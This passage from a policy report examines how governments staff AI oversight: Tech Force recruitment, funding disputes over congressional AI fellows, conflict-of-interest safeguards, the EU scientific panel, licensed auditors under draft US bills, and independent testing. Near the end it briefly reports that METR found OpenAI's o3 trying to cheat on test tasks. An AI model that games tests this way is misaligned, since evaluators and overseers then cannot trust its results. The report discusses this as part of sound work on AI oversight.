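There appears to be no public count of how many of the surge's 250 recruits stayed after the cuts of 2025. The federal workforce fell by 9.9% between September 2024 and January 2026, from about 2.31 million to 2.08 million, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026). If the recruits had left at that rate, about 225 would remain. The real number is probably lower, because the first mass dismissals, in February 2025, targeted probationary employees, who have usually been in their jobs for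 less than a year or two. Most of the surge's recruits were in that group.

President Trump turned the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, into the home of DOGE, the cost-cutting office, on the first day of his second term. Many of its staff quit or lost their jobs in the following months, and around 50 were still there in December 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

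That month, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched Tech Force to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years. The agencies that take them pay their salaries. ClearanceJobs' *200k Salaries and National Impact* (2026) reports that OPM named 29 initial partner companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and that experienced managers from industry would lead the younger recruits.

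According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), OPM assesses applicants once and gives agencies a shared list to choose from. Candidates do not have to start again with each agency, which should reduce the kind of delay that loses the EU AI Office recruits. The target is ambitious, at four times what the AI Talent Surge achieved in a year. The Digital Corps, an existing programme for early-career technologists, had only 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

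In January 2026 OPM extended the Tech Force application deadline by more than two weeks, citing "tremendous interest", but its director, Scott Kupor, did not say how many people had applied. Even if Tech Force fills all 1,000 places, it will replace fewer than one in 200 of the jobs the federal workforce lost, though only some of those were technical. A larger difficulty is that people who leave secure jobs for government now know what happened to the last group of recruits.

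Tech Force's 1,000 recruits will mostly modernise government systems rather than regulate AI. Their work could still help with AI policy, since an agency that runs its own AI systems learns where vendors' claims fail.

### Disputes over who pays

#### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who worked with Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, although one of the three fellows worked on biosecurity. Another fellow had joined Senator Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI.

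Critics worried about the funder's policy priorities and its financial ties to AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on catastrophic dangers would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected the network to promote licences that only the largest companies could get. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, had invested in Anthropic, and the philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests.

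Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select people for their views on AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, denied any financial motive and argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Senate and committee staff told Politico that fellows worked under senior aides or that the senator made the decisions.

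The denial about selection was only partly convincing. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

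The evidence that the fellows served AI companies is weaker. Congress did not pass a licensing law, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licences that June. The funder's influence on what Congress discussed is harder to rule out, because a fellow who helps choose witnesses or draft questions can change the agenda without writing a bill.

The dispute returned in 2025, this time over chip exports. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to put American customers ahead of foreign buyers for advanced chips. Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk support limits on chip exports to China, and two of Horizon's published profiles mentioned fellows' work on export controls. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The Senate added Banks's proposal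 to the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out.

Horizon replied that the host office decides what a fellow does. It had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic offices, and some of the fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation. This balance is good evidence that Horizon is not partisan, but it does not address the complaint, since a donor interested in AI risk would want fellows in both parties' offices.

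#### Fellows funded by AI companies

The AAAS cohort of six AI fellows had a more direct link to industry. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested the cohort to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023 and helped find the money. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. AAAS chose the fellows and told Bordelon that the companies had no say in who they were or where they went.

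Keeping funders out of selection prevents the crudest form of influence, but it does less about the fellows' own expectations. Two of the six had worked at large technology companies, and any of them might want to work at one later. Mundie's defence was that good policy needs advice from people who build the technology. That is a strong argument for inviting engineers to brief an office, but a weaker one for letting their companies help pay the person who writes the office's questions.

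Two of the six went to Senators Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. In principle, advisers with different funders could check each other, as rival advisers do in the worked example on lobbying, but only if the senator knew who was paying each of them.

#### Company employees on leave

Tech Force recruits can take leave from a company and return afterwards. They can also keep their shares, according to Wikipedia's *United States Tech Force*. Rob Shriver, who led OPM at the end of the Biden administration, told Nextgov that his first question was what rules would guard against conflicts of interest. A month after the launch, ethical questions remained about the managers from partner companies, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). In April, Kupor would not rule out the risk of conflicts, according to Rogelberg's *The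 Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (2026). Kupor is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund Leading the Future.

SEC lawyers could impress future employers by winning cases, but an employee on leave already has a job to return to and possibly shares in the company, so they have no such incentive to be tough on it. However, leave may attract experienced managers who would never resign, and most Tech Force jobs involve no decisions about AI rules. The risk of favoring the employer is greatest when the person helps an agency choose between vendors or write rules for the employer's products.

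### Which safeguards fit which jobs?

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal, or staying out of certain decisions | US executive branch staff must avoid matters that affect their own finances or a company that has promised them a job | With so few frontier developers, one recusal can remove much of the work |
| Disclosure | Horizon publishes its fellows' backgrounds | The public may see the non-profit but not the donor behind it |
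| Selling shares | UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic | It can cost the official a fortune |
| Waiting periods | Senior US officials may not lobby their old agency for at least a year | They deter recruits and usually allow advice behind the scenes |
| Limits on funders | TechCongress takes no corporate money and no more than 20% of its budget from one funder | It has fewer sources of money |

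The American recusal rule is a criminal law, and it applies to temporary staff as well as permanent ones. An engineer on leave from Microsoft could not help an agency choose between Microsoft and a rival without a waiver. The rule does not cover Congress, which has its own ethics rules, so a senator's office has more discretion over a fellow's conflicts of interest. One supervisor in Shorr's study kept fellows away from politically charged subjects. That avoids some conflicts, but it would also keep an AI specialist from working on AI in a year when Congress is debating it.

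David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the House's outside ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". This seems the most useful first step for fellows in Congress, and it costs almost nothing. Fellows should name the non-profit, its largest donors and their own last employer in their public profiles and introductory meetings. TechCongress's limit on funders goes further, because a programme that can survive losing any one donor has less reason to please that donor. TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and adopted its stricter policy later, so a new programme may need time to reach that standard.

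Disclosing shareholdings is not enough for someone who tests models or decides on enforcement. A tester who owns shares in one developer could gain by being lenient to it or harsh to its rivals, and colleagues would struggle to detect either. Selling the shares removes that incentive, whereas a tester recused from that developer's cases could still gain by being harsh to its rivals. Hogarth told The Star that selling "wasn't a trivial decision" because of his mortgage. American officials who must sell can defer capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. This lowers the cost of selling but does not replace the growth they give up.

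Waiting periods are hardest to apply to temporary staff. A two-year ban on joining any frontier developer would last as long as the government job, and specialists might turn down a "tour of duty" because of it. A narrower rule would suit short appointments better. Specialists could return to industry at once, but for a year they could not represent their new employer before their old agency or work on any case they had handled there.

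## Can auditors, expert panels and independent groups fill the gap?

A government can also use experts it does not employ. It can appoint scientists as part-time advisers or require AI companies to hire outside auditors. Some independent groups test AI products on their own initiative.

### The EU's scientific panel

In 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to renewable two-year terms on a scientific panel that the AI Act requires. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes the panel as a link with the scientific community, but the Act also gives it formal powers.

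The panel's most important power is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. The panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, though it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

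Scientists on the panel can use an alert to raise a danger that the AI Office's staff have missed. But they see no more of a company's records than other scientists do unless the Commission obtains them, so their alerts will mostly be based on published research and tests of public models.

The panel adds less labour than its size suggests, because members keep their main jobs and the Act sets no minimum hours. If each member gave one day a month, the panel would do about as much work as three full-time employees. At one day a week, it would do the work of 12, still less than a third of the staff in the AI Office's safety unit. National authorities can also ask the panel for help with enforcement, and may have to pay a fee.

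Panel members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must publish a declaration of interests. The independence requirement rules out the engineers who know most about how companies train the leading models. It is harder to apply to academics, many of whom receive research money or free computing power from the same companies. How large a grant is too large must be decided case by case, and a strict limit would exclude many of the best candidates.

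Industry can advise the Commission separately through its Advisory Forum, where companies, start-ups, academics, think tanks and civil society groups can openly argue for their own interests.

The panel is too new for anyone to judge its effect. The California working group that preceded SB 53 is still the best evidence that expert advice can change an AI rule.

### How licensed auditors would work

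Auditors can look inside a company, which most panel members cannot. The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 draft of *The Great American AI Act* would create *independent verification organisations*, private bodies licensed by the government to audit AI developers.

1. An organisation applies to CAISI for a licence. It submits a plan that describes its tests, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, and how it would keep its methods up to date.
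2. CAISI's director decides whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry and whether every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular dangers.
3. Within a year of the law's enactment, each large frontier developer hires a licensed organisation.
4. The developer gives the auditors access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. It can impose security rules, but the auditors must report any significant limit on what they saw.
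5. Every six months, the auditors report to CAISI on two questions: whether the developer follows its published safety plan, and whether its plan and practices reduce catastrophic risks enough.
6. The developer has 30 days to send CAISI its response, with the auditors' signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the auditors must tell CAISI within seven days. CAISI must revoke the licence of an organisation that loses its independence, relies on obsolete methods or verifies models that turn out not to be safe enough. Transformer points out that the draft would not force developers to follow their auditors' recommendations, although CAISI would know if they refused.

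The second question in step 5 goes well beyond California's SB 53. It is also much harder to answer.

In July, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require licensed auditors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which probably covers fewer than ten companies. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the auditors. Auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

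The under secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape these audits. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it had the same gap.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois may have outside audits first, as SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this the bill's main distinguishing feature, and describes the federal draft as a dramatic expansion of the idea because it requires audits twice as often, by specialised, licensed auditors.

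The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit of a lower tier of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety plan, explains any serious departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may own a stake in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

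Checking whether a company followed its plan takes less scientific expertise than judging whether the plan is good. An audit firm with a few engineers could find that a developer had skipped a promised test before a release, but it might not notice that the test was too easy. This makes yearly compliance audits practical for a state with few specialists, but a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

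Illinois's audits may never take place, because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on auditing frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

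### The case for competing private regulators

The policy researcher Dean Ball made the fullest argument for this kind of system in his April 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose one or stay out. A developer that joined and passed a yearly audit could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

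Ball gives several reasons to prefer this to one public regulator.

- Overseeing advanced AI will require AI tools, and private organisations usually adopt new technology faster than governments do.
- Congress often underfunds agencies even when both parties support their work. Ball's example is the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which runs on outdated computer systems.
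- Companies may share safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use it against them.
- Several bodies can try different methods at once, and competition discourages them from adding needless paperwork.

Ball argues that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may make it harder for government to find specialists. But he does not list hiring among the problems unique to government, because he acknowledges that the British and American institutes have recruited well. Trahan's office goes further in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), calling private auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" without offering evidence.

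Private bodies could pay more than governments. Employing ten specialists at Anthropic's average cost per employee would take about $13 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of $5 billion. Any company large enough to need a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act could afford that, so an auditor could hire people who have recently trained frontier models, the group that governments find hardest to recruit.

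Ball also responds to the worry that developers would choose the most lenient body. If the commission revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body that was careless with its other clients.

The federal bills adopt Ball's licences but leave out this incentive.

| | Ball's proposal | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
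|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that choose to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who grants licences | A commission of officials and outside appointees | CAISI | An under secretary of commerce |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| How often | Yearly | Every six months | At least every six months |
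| Developer's protection from lawsuits | Yes, for users' misuse | None | None |
| Auditor's protection from lawsuits | None proposed | Yes | Yes, except for wilful misconduct |

Both bills make participation compulsory, so they don't need to reward developers for joining. But without such a reward, a developer would lose little if its auditor lost its licence, beyond the trouble of finding another.

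### When a company chooses its auditor

The best evidence on this risk comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the normal system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

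The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. AI developers may also care more about their reputations than factories in Gujarat do. But the auditors in Gujarat measured something physical, and AI auditors would have more room to slant their conclusions.

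The small number of developers makes the problem worse. If seven companies needed licensed auditors and four organisations had a licence, most of the auditors would have one or two clients. An auditor with two clients would lose about half its income if one left after a critical report.

The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these problems. Auditors must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot demand changes to a finished report before officials see it. If a model proves unsafe, an auditor that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix keeps its licence. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment to check earlier findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But these provisions would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one when the contract ended.

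The auditor's protection from lawsuits weakens its incentive to be careful, because an auditor that was merely careless would risk its licence but not its money. Few organisations would take the work without that protection, though, since a single catastrophe could cause damage many times greater than their assets. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision, and that oversight will therefore begin too late.

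The simplest remedy is for the government to choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would remove the choice that drives Ball's competition between private bodies. As a compromise, developers could choose whose standards to follow while the government chose who checked the results. This would still allow experiments with different rules, and the checker would not depend on the developer for its next contract.

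### Who judges the auditor?

Licensing moves some, but not all, of the technical work out of government. Before granting a licence under the draft, CAISI's director would have to find the applicant's methods adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, from biological weapons to loss of control, and later notice when those methods had gone out of date. An official who can't design a good test would struggle to do either.

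Relying on auditors would still save the government work, because it would assess the methods of a handful of organisations instead of testing dozens of models a year. It could concentrate its own tests where an auditor's report looked doubtful. The FAA's supervision of Boeing shows how such an arrangement can go wrong when there are too few supervisors.

The draft's $100 million a year for CAISI would help pay for this work. CAISI could also collect fees from auditors and developers and pay technical experts above the usual federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The equivalent summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no budget for the new under secretary's office, and the fee developers would pay would cover only the cost of a public register. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the licensing office could have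 legal power but too few specialists, like the EU AI Office.

The standard itself is also hard to apply consistently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose one auditor puts the yearly chance that a model helps cause an attack killing 100,000 people at one in a million, and another puts it at one in a thousand. The first expects 0.1 deaths a year and the second expects 100. Both could be honest and competent, because nobody has good data on such rare events, but the model might pass one audit and fail the other.

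The bill includes one useful outside check, a yearly GAO report to Congress on whether there are enough auditors and how independent they are.

### What independent groups can do without access

Outsiders can run many tests without legal powers, because anyone can use a public product. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a gap that a single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden.

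Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified about 31% and 23% of these women. The difference suggests that public criticism contributed to the improvement, though two companies are a small comparison group and the first three may already have been working on a fix.

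Outsiders have also exposed a misleading claim about a general-purpose model. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Researchers noticed that Meta had entered an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked 32nd. The leaderboard is privately run, but buyers and officials also use such rankings.

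Advocacy groups can work from documents instead of running tests, as they did when they campaigned to keep the EU's public register. Neither approach reveals much about models a company uses only internally or tests it ran but did not publish.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR get further, but only with a company's permission. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025, but it found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% to 2% of its attempts at test tasks. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, so it avoids the conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors faced. But it relies on donors for money and on developers for early access, so a company that disliked its findings could decline to work with it next time.

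### Remedies for weaker groups

#### Protection for outside testing

Safety testing requires trying to defeat a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of use often forbid, so a researcher who finds a flaw can lose their account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for such research, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' control of accounts rather than copyright law.

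The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes but offers unlicensed researchers no protection. A law could protect anyone who reported a flaw to the developer first, avoided harming users and waited a fixed time before publishing. This would cost the government almost nothing. The main difficulty is telling a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, and requiring people to report flaws to the developer first would help.

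#### Access to documents

Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar right for AI would let university researchers examine the tests behind a developer's safety claims.

The FRONTIER Act offers less. Developers would have to publish redacted audit reports. Federal or state officials could ask the under secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, but journalists, academics and advocacy groups could not. The bill also exempts reports held by the government from freedom of information requests. Letting approved researchers challenge redactions would be a small change to the bill.

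Employees are another source of information. The June draft would have protected AI company staff who reported violations of federal AI law, and given reinstatement and double back pay to those who suffered retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent section.

#### Money to take part

California's utilities regulator has long required utilities to reimburse groups that represent customers in its hearings, if they made a substantial contribution to the decision. An AI regulator could charge frontier developers in the same way, so that a consumer group could afford an engineer for the months it takes to develop a technical standard. The EU does something similar on a smaller scale by paying four organisations for standards work.

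California's method pays groups for useful work, whether or not they agree with the regulator. But they are paid afterwards, which is little help to a group that cannot pay its staff in the meantime, and the regulator decides which contributions were useful. Advance grants would solve the timing problem, and an independent body could decide who received them.

#### Public computing power

The Great American AI Act draft would also write into law the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers data, training and computing power. Academics and non-profits could use it to run large experiments on models whose developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and to develop tests that auditors could later use. More computing power would not let them examine closed models, so it would help most if they also had rights of access to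 those models.
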